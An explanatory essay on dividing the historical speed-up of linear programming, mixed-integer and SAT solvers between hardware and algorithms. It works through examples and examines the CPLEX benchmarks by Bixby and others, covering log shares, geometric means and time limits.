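# How much of the speed-up in linear programming, SAT and other solvers came from hardware, and how much from algorithms

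## How a speed-up is divided between hardware and algorithms

A solver is a program that takes any problem of a given type and returns a solution, usually with a proof that the solution is right or that no better one exists. Planners use solvers to schedule crews and run refineries, and engineers use them to check chip designs. Over the decades, better hardware and better algorithms have made solvers thousands to millions of times faster. Several research groups have tried to work out how much each contributed, some by running old and new software on the same machines, and their published estimates vary widely.

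### The problems

A linear program (LP) is a problem of maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Suppose a workshop makes tables and benches. A table earns €50 and needs 6 hours of work and 1 sheet of plywood; a bench earns €40 and needs 4 hours and 2 sheets. The workshop has 24 hours and 6 sheets. If it makes x tables and y benches, the LP is to maximise 50x + 40y subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6 and x, y ≥ 0. Bixby (2017), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, calls the two parts of such a problem the economic objective and the resource constraints. *Optimization/Mathematical Programming*, an essay from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, describes the typical purpose as deciding how best to use scarce resources.

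The best plan here is 3 tables and 1.5 benches, which earns €210. No plan can earn more, because multiplying the hours constraint by 7.5 and the plywood constraint by 5, then adding the two, gives 50x + 40y ≤ 210.

A mixed-integer program (MIP, or MILP in some papers) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the workshop can make only whole tables and benches, rounding the LP answer does not work. Rounding up to 3 tables and 2 benches would take 26 hours, which is too long, and rounding down to 3 tables and 1 bench would earn only €190, while 4 tables and no benches would earn €200. MIP solvers find such answers by branch-and-bound, which Land and Doig first described in 1960. The LP answer has 1.5 benches, so the solver splits the problem into a branch with at most 1 bench and a branch with at least 2. With at least 2 benches, the workshop can earn no more than €180. With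 at most 1, it could earn about €207, but only by making 3⅓ tables, so the solver splits this branch again. At most 3 tables gives €190, and at least 4 gives €200. No remaining branch could beat €200, so the tree of five small LPs, called nodes, proves that this is the best answer. Real trees are much bigger, and one MIP tested in *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (Maher, Ralphs and Shinano, 2021) took more than 150,000 nodes.

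SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The formula "(a or b) and (not a or b) and (not b or c)" is satisfiable. The first two parts require b to be true, the third then requires c to be true, and a can be either. Adding "and (not b or not c)" makes the formula unsatisfiable. Three variables allow eight assignments, few enough to check by hand. But each further variable doubles the number, and formulas from chip design can have tens of thousands of variables.

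A solver's speed determines what it can be used for. The first LP solved by the simplex algorithm, in 1947, had 9 constraints and 77 variables and, by Bixby's account, took 120 man-days. A plan that takes all night to compute can guide the next day's work, but nobody can recompute it in time if a lorry breaks down at noon. Speed also affects which problems people formulate. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) observe in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* that modellers rely on what current solvers can handle, so test collections contain too few of the problems that those solvers handle badly.

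### The two-by-two test

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old solver on an old machine needs 1,000 seconds for some problem. A two-by-two test runs old and new software on both old and new machines:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1,000 s | 50 s |
| New software | 100 s | 5 s |

The hardware factor, here 20, is how many times faster the same program runs on the newer machine. The algorithmic factor, here 10, is how many times faster the newer program runs on the same machine. Their product, 200, is the whole speed-up from 1,000 seconds to 5.

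A 20-fold speed-up from hardware and a 10-fold speed-up from algorithms should not be read as two-thirds hardware and one-third algorithms. Dividing the credit that way would give one part in 21 to software that had not improved at all, since its factor would be 1. Counting the seconds saved is no better, because the count depends on which change comes first. A new machine saves 950 of the 995 seconds if it arrives before the new software, but only 95 if it arrives afterwards.

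Logarithms get around both difficulties because they turn a product into a sum. A factor of 20 is about 4.3 doublings, a factor of 10 about 3.3, and a factor of 200 about 7.6. The log share of a factor is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total speed-up:

- hardware: log 20 / log 200 ≈ 57%
- algorithms: log 10 / log 200 ≈ 43%

A factor of 1 now gets a share of zero, and the order of the changes makes no difference. The shares still do not show what caused the speed-up. Faster machines let researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms sooner, as *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) argues for artificial intelligence. A two-by-two test would count the gain from those algorithms as entirely algorithmic, even though hardware helped researchers find them.

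The hardware and algorithm factors do not always multiply to the total speed-up. Suppose the new software on the new machine takes 2 seconds instead of 5. The total speed-up is then 500, but the hardware factor of 20 times the algorithm factor of 10 is still 200. The remaining factor of 2.5 appears only when both changes are made, so it can't be credited to either one alone. On a logarithmic scale, hardware alone accounts for about 48% of the total, algorithms alone for 37%, and the combination for the other 15%.

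An experimenter who has only three of the four runs cannot detect that extra factor and will unknowingly credit it to either hardware or algorithms. If the run of new software on the old machine is missing, the two programs can be compared only on the new machine, where the algorithmic factor is 50/2, or 25, and the algorithms' share is 52%. If the run of old software on the new machine is missing, the algorithmic factor is 10, the hardware factor is 100/2, or 50, and the algorithms' share is 37%. Both calculations are correct, but algorithms contributed more than hardware in the first and less in the second.

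Studies often lack results for some of the four combinations of old and new solvers with old and new hardware. Koch and colleagues explain that new parallel programs written for 64-bit processors, for example, will not start on hardware from 2001. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested all four combinations and compared how many formulas each solved within 900 seconds. These counts show whether new solvers or new hardware helped more, but they don't give a speed-up factor for each that could be multiplied together.

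The combined speed-up can also be smaller than the product of the two separate speed-ups. Koch and colleagues note that chip makers now mostly add processor cores, which help in MIP solving by working on many branch-and-bound nodes at once, while better algorithms mostly reduce the number of nodes. Having fewer nodes leaves less work to divide among the cores. In the invented example, the solver with both improvements might then take 8 seconds, a total speed-up of 125 instead of 200.

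### From one problem to many

The doubling time of a speed-up is the time in which its factor doubles at its average pace. It equals the number of years times log 2, divided by the log of the factor. If 20 years lie between old and new in the first version of the example, the hardware factor of 20 doubled every 4.6 years, the algorithmic factor of 10 every 6 years, and the total of 200 every 2.6 years. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives a doubling time of 13 months for solver software on a benchmark of 1,892 MIPs. Over the 21 years of that record, this pace would compound to a factor of several hundred thousand. A doubling time is an average, so one big jump followed by years without progress can have the same doubling time as steady improvement.

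A speed-up measured on a single problem is unreliable. Maher and colleagues ran one solver five times on the same MIP, changing only the order of the constraints, which does not change the problem mathematically. The running time varied from 22 to 100 seconds. Researchers therefore average over many problems, and the choice of average matters a good deal.

Most studies average speed-ups across problems using the geometric mean, which for n speed-ups is the nth root of their product. For speed-ups of 1, 10 and 100, the geometric mean is 10. The arithmetic mean is 37, and nearly all of that comes from one problem. The arithmetic mean can also make each of two programs look faster than the other. If a new program is four times faster than the old one on one problem and four times slower on another, the arithmetic mean speed-up is about 2.1 whichever program is compared with the other. The geometric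 mean is 1 in both directions. *How not to lie with statistics*, an article on benchmarking computers, recommends the geometric mean for ratios because the arithmetic mean leads to mistaken conclusions. If the hardware and algorithmic factors multiply to give the total speed-up on every problem, their geometric means also multiply to give the average total, so log shares can be calculated for the whole test set. However, the geometric mean gives a one-second problem as much weight as a one-day problem, so it does not show how many hours a new solver would save a user.

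Very short runs can still distort the average, since a drop from 0.2 to 0.05 seconds counts as a fourfold speed-up. The standard remedy is the shifted geometric mean, which is computed by adding a fixed number of seconds to every running time, taking the geometric mean, and subtracting the same number. *H-PDLP* (2026), a paper on an LP solver for graphics processors, uses a shift of 10 seconds. With that shift, the fourfold speed-up enters the average as a gain of 1.5%.

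A comparison also depends on which solver is run. A virtual best solver is a hypothetical solver that uses the fastest available program for each problem. If solver A needs 10 seconds for one problem and 1,000 for another, and solver B needs 500 and 20, the virtual best needs 10 and 20. Koch and colleagues chose this measure because the three main commercial MIP solvers had roughly the same average time on a 2010 test set, yet on single problems the fastest could be 1,000 times faster than the slowest. Comparing the virtual best at two dates measures the progress of the whole field. However, it overstates the speed available to any one customer, and a larger group of solvers is more likely to include a fast one.

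Experimenters also set a time limit, at which they stop a run and count the problem as unsolved. A stopped run would have taken an unknown amount longer, so using the limit as its time in an average makes the slower program, usually the old one, look faster than it was. Leaving stopped runs out of the average removes the hardest problems, which are often the ones where the new program gained most.

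Suppose the time limit is 1,000 seconds, the old program would have needed 50,000 and the new one needs 10. The true speed-up is 5,000, but if the old program's time is recorded as the limit, the measured speed-up is only 100. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, it would be 1,000. *H-PDLP* follows the common practice of recording the limit for unsolved problems. Some studies record ten times the limit as a penalty, which can overstate the speed-up. Koch and colleagues warn that an experimenter who can choose both the problems and the limit can obtain any speed-up by adding problems that the old programs cannot solve and raising the limit.

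### What counts as an algorithm, and what as hardware

In these studies, "algorithm" covers several kinds of software improvement. It includes new ideas, such as the clause learning that transformed SAT solving in the late 1990s, in which the solver records the cause of each dead end so as not to repeat it. It also includes better coding of old ideas, such as linear algebra that skips zeros more cleverly. It includes tuning, and Koch and colleagues concede that developers have tuned their solvers considerably on the public MIP test sets, which may exaggerate progress. Finally, it includes the choice of method. Koch and colleagues write that in LP a given algorithm in a given solver often did not get faster, but the fastest choice today beats the fastest choice of 2001. Maher and colleagues would prefer to separate the mathematical algorithm from the program that implements it, but they concede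 that a full separation is impractical and that people can only measure the implementation.

"Hardware" covers clock speed, the size and speed of memory, how a processor handles instructions, and the number of cores. Higher clock speed and faster memory access speed up old code unchanged. New processor instructions, such as those that operate on several numbers at once, help only after a programmer recompiles the code, and extra cores barely help until someone redesigns the algorithm to use them.

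Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, don't fit clearly under either hardware or algorithms, and experiments account for them differently. Koch and colleagues ran old solvers as the vendors had originally compiled them, so their algorithmic factor includes any gain from better compilers. That gain was probably small, because one part of the solver CPLEX that had apparently not changed between the 2000 and 2019 versions ran equally fast in both on the same machine. Fichte and colleagues recompiled two of their three old SAT solvers with a modern compiler, so the old code also benefited from any compiler improvements.

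Speed-ups from parallel code are harder to attribute to hardware or algorithms. Koch and colleagues let new solvers use up to eight threads (strands of computation that run side by side), while Fichte and colleagues admitted only solvers that run on a single core. *A parallel pull labelling algorithm for the resource constrained shortest path problem* (2025) reports that a routing algorithm ran 1.8 to 2.4 times faster from spreading the work over several cores, 1.4 times faster from instructions that handle several numbers at once, 1.7 times faster from searching from both ends of the route, and around 4 times faster from everything together. Searching from both ends is an algorithmic idea. The other two gains need both new code and a machine that can exploit it, so a test of old and new software on old and new hardware would show them only when the new software runs on the new hardware,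 as part of the extra speed-up that neither produces alone.

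## Linear programming, 1988 to 2004

Robert Bixby recalls in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) that the general view among specialists in the mid-1980s was that machines would keep getting faster but that the simplex algorithm, after nearly 40 years of development, would not improve much more. Bixby, a mathematician at Rice University, was then writing his own LP solver, CPLEX. He recalls in *Linear Programming* (2022) that he looked for research funding in 1987 and 1988, got none, and founded a company to sell the program instead.

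The leading codes of the time, MPSX/370 and MPS III, still failed on problems that now look small. Bixby cites Martin Grötschel and Olaf Holland, who were working on the travelling salesman problem and complained that even highly praised commercial codes had trouble with some of their LPs. These LPs had about 1,500 constraints and took almost three hours, if the code solved them at all. An airline model with 4,420 constraints was reputed to be unsolvable.

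### Simplex and barrier methods

The constraints of an LP enclose a region of possible plans with flat sides and corners. If there is a best plan, at least one corner is a best plan. In the workshop example of tables and benches, the region has four corners: make nothing, make 4 tables, make 3 benches, or make 3 tables and 1.5 benches. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better.

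Suppose the method starts with a plan to make nothing. A table earns €50 and a bench €40, so the method adds as many tables as possible. There is enough plywood for 6 tables but only enough hours for 4, which earn €200. A bench takes 4 hours, so making one now means making two-thirds of a table less. That gives up €33.33 to earn €40, so the exchange is profitable, and it continues until the plywood runs out at 1.5 benches. The plan is then 3 tables and 1.5 benches, which earn €210, and any further exchange would lose money.

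Developers call the choice of what to increase "pricing" and the check for which constraint runs out first the "ratio test". Both require a lot of computation in a large LP, because at every step the solver has to solve two systems of linear equations, each with as many equations as the LP has constraints.

The dual simplex method, which Lemke proposed in 1954, reaches the best plan through plans that earn too much because they break a constraint. Each step repairs one broken constraint. In the workshop, it might start with 6 benches, which use exactly 24 hours and would earn €240 but need 12 sheets of plywood when there are only 6. Replacing 1.5 benches with a table leaves the hours unchanged, saves 2 sheets and lowers earnings by €10. Three such exchanges remove the shortage of 6 sheets and give 3 tables and 1.5 benches, which again earn €210.

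This is equivalent to running the ordinary (primal) simplex method on a second LP, called the dual, whose variables are prices for the hours and the plywood. Its solution here is €7.50 per hour and €5 per sheet, the same multipliers used to prove that no plan can earn more than €210. Until about 1990, commercial codes used the dual method almost only inside branch-and-bound. The method suits branch-and-bound because, when a new limit such as "at most 1 bench" is added, the old best plan earns too much and breaks only that limit.

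Barrier methods, or interior-point methods, cross the inside of the region instead of following its edges. They grew out of a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar. For the workshop, a barrier method would maximise

50x + 40y + w [ln(24 − 6x − 4y) + ln(6 − x − 2y) + ln x + ln y]

where x is the number of tables, y the number of benches and w a positive weight. The logarithms fall towards minus infinity as a plan approaches any side of the region, so the best plan for this formula always lies inside. With w = 10 it is about 3.1 tables and 1 bench, which earns €195. With w = 1 it is 3.06 tables and 1.38 benches, which earns €208, and with w = 0.1 the plan earns €209.80. The solver lowers the weight in stages and follows these plans towards the corner.

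A barrier method takes few steps, but each requires a lot of computation. It also stops near the best corner, so solvers then use simplex steps to reach the corner itself, a procedure called crossover. On a 45,083-variable part of an American Airlines crew-scheduling problem in 1989, a barrier code took 31 steps and 43 seconds on a Cray supercomputer. Crossover took another 327 steps and 31 seconds.

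### What made the code faster

The "unsolvable" airline model, which assigns aircraft to flights, shows how much pricing matters. In 1987 CPLEX 1.0 ran on it for seven hours on a Cray without finding a feasible corner. The model was degenerate, meaning that so many constraints met at the same corners that the simplex method could take many steps without leaving one. An engineer at Cray then solved the model in 1,200 seconds with a barrier code and advised Bixby to give up on simplex. Bixby guessed that the dual LP might be less degenerate, so he tried the dual simplex method and then changed its pricing.

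Dantzig's pricing rule picks the variable with the highest gain per unit. The choice depends on the units, because a workshop that counted benches in pairs would see €80 per pair and start with benches. Steepest-edge pricing instead divides the gain by the distance that the whole plan moves, and so picks the edge that climbs most steeply. The dual version uses the same idea to decide which broken constraint to repair. Each step costs more, but the solver usually needs far fewer of them. Bixby gives these times for the airline model, all with CPLEX 3.0 on one Hewlett-Packard workstation:

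| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Primal simplex, partial pricing | 27,765 |
| Dual simplex, Dantzig's pricing | 2,440 |
| Barrier | 1,400 |
| Dual simplex, steepest-edge pricing | 273 |

Steepest-edge pricing made the dual method nine times faster and put it well ahead of the barrier method. Without it, barrier would have won.

Better sparse linear algebra made each simplex step faster. Almost all the coefficients in a large LP are zero, because a typical constraint involves only a few variables. Bixby and Rothberg (2003), in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs*, list a model with 10.8 million constraints and 19.9 million variables. A full table of its coefficients would have more than 200 trillion entries, but only 49 million are nonzero. Good sparse code first finds which parts of an answer can be nonzero and then computes only those.

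Presolve shrinks the model before the main algorithm starts. If someone added the rule "at most 10 tables" to the workshop's LP, presolve would delete it, since 24 hours allow only 4. Presolve also removes variables whose values the constraints already determine. The idea predates 1988, and one of the first presolve routines that worked well was in Whizard, an extension of MPS III from about 1980.

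In barrier methods, most of the work at each step is a Cholesky factorisation, which splits a large symmetric matrix into a triangular matrix and its mirror image so that the solver can find the unknowns one after another. The order of elimination matters a great deal. Starting with a constraint that shares variables with all the others links every remaining constraint to every other and fills the matrix with new nonzero entries, while leaving that constraint until last adds none.

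In the early to mid-1990s, CPLEX's developers worked with the computer maker SGI on a better barrier code. By Bixby's account, a better elimination order sped it up by a factor of 3 to 4, running on eight processors by another factor of 4 to 5, and SGI's latest hardware by another factor of 3 to 4. The result was about 40 times as fast as IBM's rival code, OSL. When American Airlines and US Air were considering a merger, OSL took three to four hours to evaluate their combined fleet, and the new code took five minutes.

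Competition from barrier methods also pushed developers to improve simplex, and simplex kept pace. Bixby reports in a later edition of *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* that, on models with at least 50,000 constraints, dual simplex was 2.7 times as fast as primal simplex and 1.06 times as fast as barrier.

### Bixby's measurements

Bixby (2002), in *Solving Real-World Linear Programs*, traced the progress of LP computation since 1987, and he updated his figures for CPLEX in 2004:

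| | 1988 to 2002 | 1988 to 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic factor | 2,360 | 3,300 |
| Hardware factor | 800 | 1,600 |
| Product | 1.9 million | 5.3 million |
| Algorithms' log share | 54% | 52% |

(In his 2012 history, the line for the total reads "3300 · 2000". This is a misprint for 1,600, because the product beside it is 5,280,000.)

On a log scale, algorithms and machines contributed almost equally to the speed-up, although Bixby calls the algorithmic gain far greater. The algorithmic factor is about twice the hardware factor, a difference of only one doubling. Over 16 years, the algorithmic factor doubled 11.7 times, or once every 16 months, and the hardware factor doubled 10.6 times, or once every 18 months.

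No single test could cover more than ten years of solvers, so Bixby combined several. The largest used 680 LPs from real applications, limited each run to four days, and compared two methods by the geometric mean of the 680 ratios of their times. The combined speed-up factor is therefore not the average on any one collection of problems, and it probably mixes easier early models with much larger later ones.

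The hardware factor covers the move from workstations to PCs, and Bixby multiplied it by the algorithmic factor to get the total. This assumes that old and new codes gained equally from the new machines. Testing this assumption would require running the 2004 code on a 1988 machine.

The algorithmic factor also depends on which methods Bixby timed. The 1988 time is for primal simplex. For the later date, he ran primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier on every model and counted only the fastest, which amounts to a virtual best solver inside a single product. He admits that people can dispute this choice. In the 2003 comparison, the best of the three was 7.5 times faster than primal simplex alone. Dividing the algorithmic factor of 2,360 by 7.5 suggests that primal simplex became roughly 315 times faster and that the rest of the gain came from having two more methods to choose from.

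A user who cannot predict which of the three methods will be fastest can run them side by side on one processor and stop when one finishes. This takes at most about three times as long as running the fastest alone, so the speed-up is still at least a factor of 1,100. With that figure, the algorithms' log share falls from 52% to 49%. Bixby was strict with the new code in another respect, because he included crossover time in every barrier run.

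I would worry more about the starting point.

CPLEX 1.0 was a new program from a small company and may have been slower than the best mainframe codes of the time. Bixby's history describes a 1986 comparison in which LINDO, the best of the PC codes, ran 166 times slower than MPSX/370 did on a mainframe. The mainframe was about 15 times faster than the PC, so the software accounted for the remaining factor of about 11. If CPLEX 1.0 had a similar handicap, part of its 3,300-fold improvement was catching up with older codes rather than progress by the field as a whole. Bixby was also measuring a product he had created, but the length of the record and the size of the tests make the broad result hard to dismiss.

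In 2012 Bixby wrote that the standard LP algorithms had seen essentially no improvement since 2004, and that about 2% of real-world MIPs could not be solved because their underlying LPs were too difficult. By 2022 he dated the standstill from 2004 to about 2015 and estimated that simplex had since become about three times faster on large models. Later tests by other researchers also found slower progress in LP after 2001. If the 16-month doubling time had continued from 2004 to 2015, it would have produced a further speed-up of about 300 times.

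### The production-planning model and the 82 years

The most quoted figure in this history comes from a single model, a production plan with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On 13 November 2002, Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on it, using a PC with a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 processor. The run finished after 29.8 days. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours, the 2002 version 86.7 seconds and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds.

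Algorithms contributed a speed-up of about 43,500 times from 1988 to 2003, made up of a factor of 480 by 1997 and a further factor of 91 over the next six years. According to Bixby's 2015 slides, the algorithm was Dantzig's primal simplex, so the gain on this model came from improving the 1947 method, not from switching to dual simplex or barrier.

The model is far from typical. Its speed-up is 13 times Bixby's average of 3,300, and he writes elsewhere that primal simplex is now rarely the fastest of the three methods. If the four-day limit from his largest test had applied, the measured speed-up would have been only about 5,800.

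In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) used the model in a report on computing research, where it claimed that algorithms had improved faster than Moore's law. The council, which credited the example to Grötschel, wrote that the model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and algorithms of the day, and took about a minute in 2003. That is a speed-up by a factor of about 43 million, which the council split into a factor of 1,000 from faster processors and a factor of 43,000 from better algorithms.

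Nobody measured the 82 years. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 29,800 days, or 81.6 years, which rounds to the council's figure. The two-by-two table for this model has two measured times and two that depend on the assumed hardware factor:

| | 1988 machine | 2.0 GHz Pentium 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 code | 82 years (calculated) | 29.8 days (measured) |
| 2003 code | 16 hours (calculated) | 59.1 seconds (measured) |

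The calculated times also assume that a 1988 machine could have held the model in memory. Storing just one eight-byte number for each variable takes 12.7 megabytes, and the PCs in the 1986 comparison had 640 kilobytes.

The factor of 43,000 for algorithms thus comes from real runs, although on an unusual model, while the 1,000 for hardware looks like a round number. Cook (2012), in *Moore's law squared*, also uses round numbers to report Bixby's conclusion that, from 1987 to 2002, machines and algorithms each contributed three orders of magnitude, together enough to cut a year's computation to less than 30 seconds. On a log scale, the council's figures attribute 61% of the speed-up to algorithms, compared with 52% in Bixby's averages. Using Bixby's hardware factors of 800 or 1,600 instead of 1,000 would change the 82 years to 65 or 131.

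## Mixed-integer programming, 1991 to 2012

A MIP solver benefits from every improvement in LP, but it can gain far more by visiting fewer nodes of its branch-and-bound tree. In his 2017 slides, Bixby describes a supply-chain model on which CPLEX 5.0 (1997) worked through 489,870 nodes in 58 minutes, while CPLEX 11.0 (2007) needed 12 nodes and 0.63 seconds. He does not name the machines, so faster hardware may explain some of the drop in time, but not the drop in nodes. The average node took about seven times as long in the newer version, because the code did much more work at each one.

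### How a solver shrinks the tree

This table lists the five nodes of the workshop's tree:

| Node | Added limits | LP answer | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 tables, 1.5 benches | €210 |
| 2 | at most 1 bench | 3⅓ tables, 1 bench | €206.67 |
| 3 | at least 2 benches | 2 tables, 2 benches | €180 |
| 4 | at most 1 bench, at most 3 tables | 3 tables, 1 bench | €190 |
| 5 | at most 1 bench, at least 4 tables | 4 tables, no benches | €200 |

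The solver splits a node only if its LP answer contains a fraction and its earnings could still beat the best whole-number plan so far. It therefore tracks two numbers, the earnings of that plan and the most any unfinished branch could earn (the bound). After node 3 these are €180 and €206.67, and after node 5 both are €200.

The size of the tree depends on which variable the solver splits and which node it takes next. According to Bixby, the first commercial code to use branch-and-bound, LP/90/94, ran in the mid-1960s on a machine with only tape storage, so it had to follow each branch to the bottom before it could try another. Britain's National Coal Board still used it to choose which mines to close. The codes of the 1970s could jump between branches and used the results of earlier splits to estimate which variable to split next.

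A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra constraint that every whole-number plan satisfies but the current LP answer does not. In the workshop, adding an eighth of the hours constraint to a quarter of the plywood constraint gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x + y must be a whole number, it can be at most 4, which rules out the plan of 3 tables and 1.5 benches. With this cut, the LP at node 1 gives 4 tables and no benches, so the tree has one node instead of five.

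Real models usually still need some branching after cuts are added, and every cut makes the LPs larger. *An open, reproducible branch-and-cut for the capacitated profitable tour problem* (2026) tested cuts on 76 examples of a routing problem with limited vehicle capacity. Cuts based on that capacity reduced the average tree by a factor of nearly 11, from 2,290 nodes to 214, but reduced the running time by a factor of only 2.4, from 54.7 seconds to 22.8. These times understate the gain because runs were stopped at 300 seconds, and the solver finished 52 of the problems without these cuts and 64 with them. The solver also searched for comb inequalities, another well-known family of cuts, but never found any to add. *Complexity of optimizing over the integers* (2021) notes that solvers become massively worse if they use only cuts and never branch.

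Presolve can matter even more in MIP than in LP, because it can use the fact that variables are whole numbers. One example is maximising x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y are whole numbers and can be negative. The LP answer is always ½. Whenever branch-and-bound forces one variable to a whole number, the other becomes a fraction, so the search can continue through ever larger values without end. Presolve divides the constraint by 2 and, because x + y must be a whole number, rounds the limit down from ½ to 0. Bixby met this difficulty in a customer's model with only 51 variables, where neither the best solution nor the bound had changed after 1.4 days and 32 million nodes.

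Presolve also tightens constraints. Suppose the workshop must first rent a saw for €70, and let s be 1 if it does and 0 if not. The workshop can make at most 4 tables or 3 benches, so a modeller might write x + y ≤ 7s. The LP solution is then 3 tables and 1.5 benches with 64% of a saw, for a profit of €165. If presolve replaces the constraint with x ≤ 4s and y ≤ 3s, the same plan needs 75% of a saw and the profit falls to €157.50. The best whole-number plan earns €130, so the new bound is closer to the true optimum and the solver can discard branches sooner.

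Heuristics search quickly for good whole-number plans, for instance by rounding an LP answer and fixing any constraints the rounding violated. Finding a good plan early lets the solver skip branches that cannot beat it, though heuristics don't lower the bound. If a heuristic had found the plan of 4 tables at the start, the solver could have stopped after node 3. Every whole-number plan without the saw earns a multiple of €10, so a branch with a bound of €206.67 cannot beat €200.

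### Twelve versions of CPLEX

In late 2007 Bixby recompiled all twelve versions of CPLEX that could solve MIPs, from version 1.2 (1991) to version 11, and ran them on identical machines. He gave each version up to 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, on each of 1,892 models from universities and industry. (His slides and other accounts of the test give the number as 1,852.) He drew the models from a library of 2,791 after removing duplicates, 22 models with very hard LPs and 559 that were too easy. Koch and colleagues point out that discarding more easy models increases the measured speed-up.

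Bixby compared each version with the one before it. For each pair, he took the models that at least one of the two versions had solved, counted any unfinished run as 30,000 seconds, and calculated the geometric mean of the ratios of the two versions' times. He then multiplied the eleven means and got an algorithmic factor of 29,530, which he usually reports as "over 29,000".

The gains were uneven. Version 2.1 was 3.1 times as fast as version 1.2, but some of that may have been catching up with older codes, which already had sophisticated tree searches, since 1.2 was the first CPLEX release with MIP. Version 3.0, in 1994, brought a further factor of nearly 5.5, which Bixby attributes to a more mature dual simplex method. That gain is also part of his LP factor of 3,300, so multiplying the LP and MIP factors would count it twice. The biggest gain, a factor of more than 10, came with version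 6.5 in 1998.

Bixby later extended the record with Gurobi, a solver from a company he co-founded. Gurobi 1.0 was about as fast as CPLEX 11 in 2009, and version 5.0 was 16.2 times as fast as 1.0, according to his 2012 history. Multiplying this by the CPLEX speed-up gives a factor of about 470,000 over 21 years, or a doubling every 13 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* quotes this doubling time for MIP solvers. In his 2017 slides, Bixby gave a factor of only 9.3 for the same Gurobi versions, without explaining the change. With that figure, the doubling time would be 14 months.

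### The jump of 1998

Most of the ideas behind the 1998 jump were old. In 1954 Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson used cuts to find the shortest tour of 42 cities, and a few years later Ralph Gomory published a general method for generating cuts. In 1983 Crowder, Johnson and Padberg added cuts and presolve to IBM's commercial code MPSX/370 and solved real models that had looked intractable. Van Roy and Wolsey did the same with another commercial code, SCICONIC, in 1987. But the versions sold to customers hardly changed. Bixby writes that until the late 1990s commercial MIP codes got faster only because machines and LP algorithms did, and he blames the stagnation on the dominance of the 1970s codes.

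For version 6.5, CPLEX's developers tried to put as much of this literature as they could into one program. They added at least nine families of cuts, many small presolve steps and 12 heuristics to try at the first node. They also applied presolve again inside the tree, where the limits added by branching often fix the values of other variables. Bixby labels the result "Mined Theoretical Backlog" in his chart.

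On a log scale, the tenfold gain from the 1998 release accounts for more than a fifth of the gain from 1991 to 2007. Dating it to 1998 makes sense for customers, who could not buy it earlier, but is misleading as a measure of how quickly researchers were finding better algorithms. If the gain were spread evenly over the thirty years in which the theory built up, it would be a doubling every nine years. A record that starts in 1991 includes the benefit of ideas from before 1991, but not the years researchers spent on them.

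Better hardware may have been necessary for some of these ideas, but the experiments of 1983 and 1987 show that several already worked on the machines of the time. The theory still needed more work before solvers could use it, however. Specialists considered Gomory's cuts useless in practice until Egon Balas and others revived them decades later. Making dozens of methods work together, on models the developers had never seen and without any adjustment by the user, was an advance in its own right. Bixby thinks none of the leading MIP researchers would have believed it possible beforehand.

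The speed-ups continued after 1998, so the backlog was not the only source of progress. But the gains from clearing it were a one-time catch-up, which makes them a poor basis for extrapolating.

### Chained and direct comparisons

Andrea Lodi, of the University of Bologna, compared CPLEX 1.2 directly with CPLEX 11.0 on 1,734 models and found a geometric mean speed-up of 67.9, according to Koch and colleagues. Bixby's figure for the same two versions is more than 400 times higher. At Lodi's figure, the speed doubled every 32 months, compared with every 13 months at Bixby's.

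Much of the difference comes from how the two methods treat unsolved models. Suppose three successive versions of a solver would need these times on two models, but the experimenter stops every run after 1,000 seconds:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | True speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 s | 100 s | 10 s | 100 |
| Q | 100,000 s | 10,000 s | 100 s | 1,000 |

The true geometric mean speed-up is about 316. A direct comparison of versions 1 and 3 gives a speed-up of 100 on P but only 10 on Q, because version 1's time on Q is recorded as 1,000 seconds instead of 100,000. The geometric mean from this comparison is about 32.

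Bixby's method compares versions 1 and 2 on P alone, because neither version solves Q, and gives a speed-up of 10. Between versions 2 and 3, the speed-up is 10 on both models, so the chained speed-up is 10 × 10, or 100. If Q had been kept in the comparison of versions 1 and 2, it would have counted as a factor of 1, and the chained result would also have been 32. Leaving Q out has the same effect as assuming that it sped up as much as P. Chaining and direct comparison always agree when every step uses the same models.

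So far, chaining is closer to the truth, though still too low. If we add a model R that takes 2,000 seconds in all three versions, no version solves it within the limit, so Bixby's method excludes it and the chained result stays at 100. But the true mean falls to about 46 because R did not get faster, so chaining now overstates the speed-up by a factor of about two. A direct comparison that included R as a factor of 1 would give only 10.

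Both problems could be large in the real test. Version 1.2 solved 15.0% of the 1,852 models within the time limit and version 11.0 solved 67.1%, so at most 278 models have a measured finishing time in both. Nobody knows how long version 1.2 would have taken on the roughly 960 models that only version 11.0 solved, and neither version solved the remaining 600 or so within the limit. Bixby's early factors are also based on the small minority of models that the early versions could solve, while his later factors cover many harder models, so 29,530 is not the average speed-up of any fixed collection.

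Lodi's figure is best read as a lower bound. Version 11.0 solved about 1,243 of his 1,734 models, so at least 490 must have remained unsolved. If he recorded the time limit for both versions on those models, as is customary, each counts as no speed-up. Leaving out 490 such models would raise his mean to about 360. Even that would understate the speed-up on the models that version 1.2 failed to solve.

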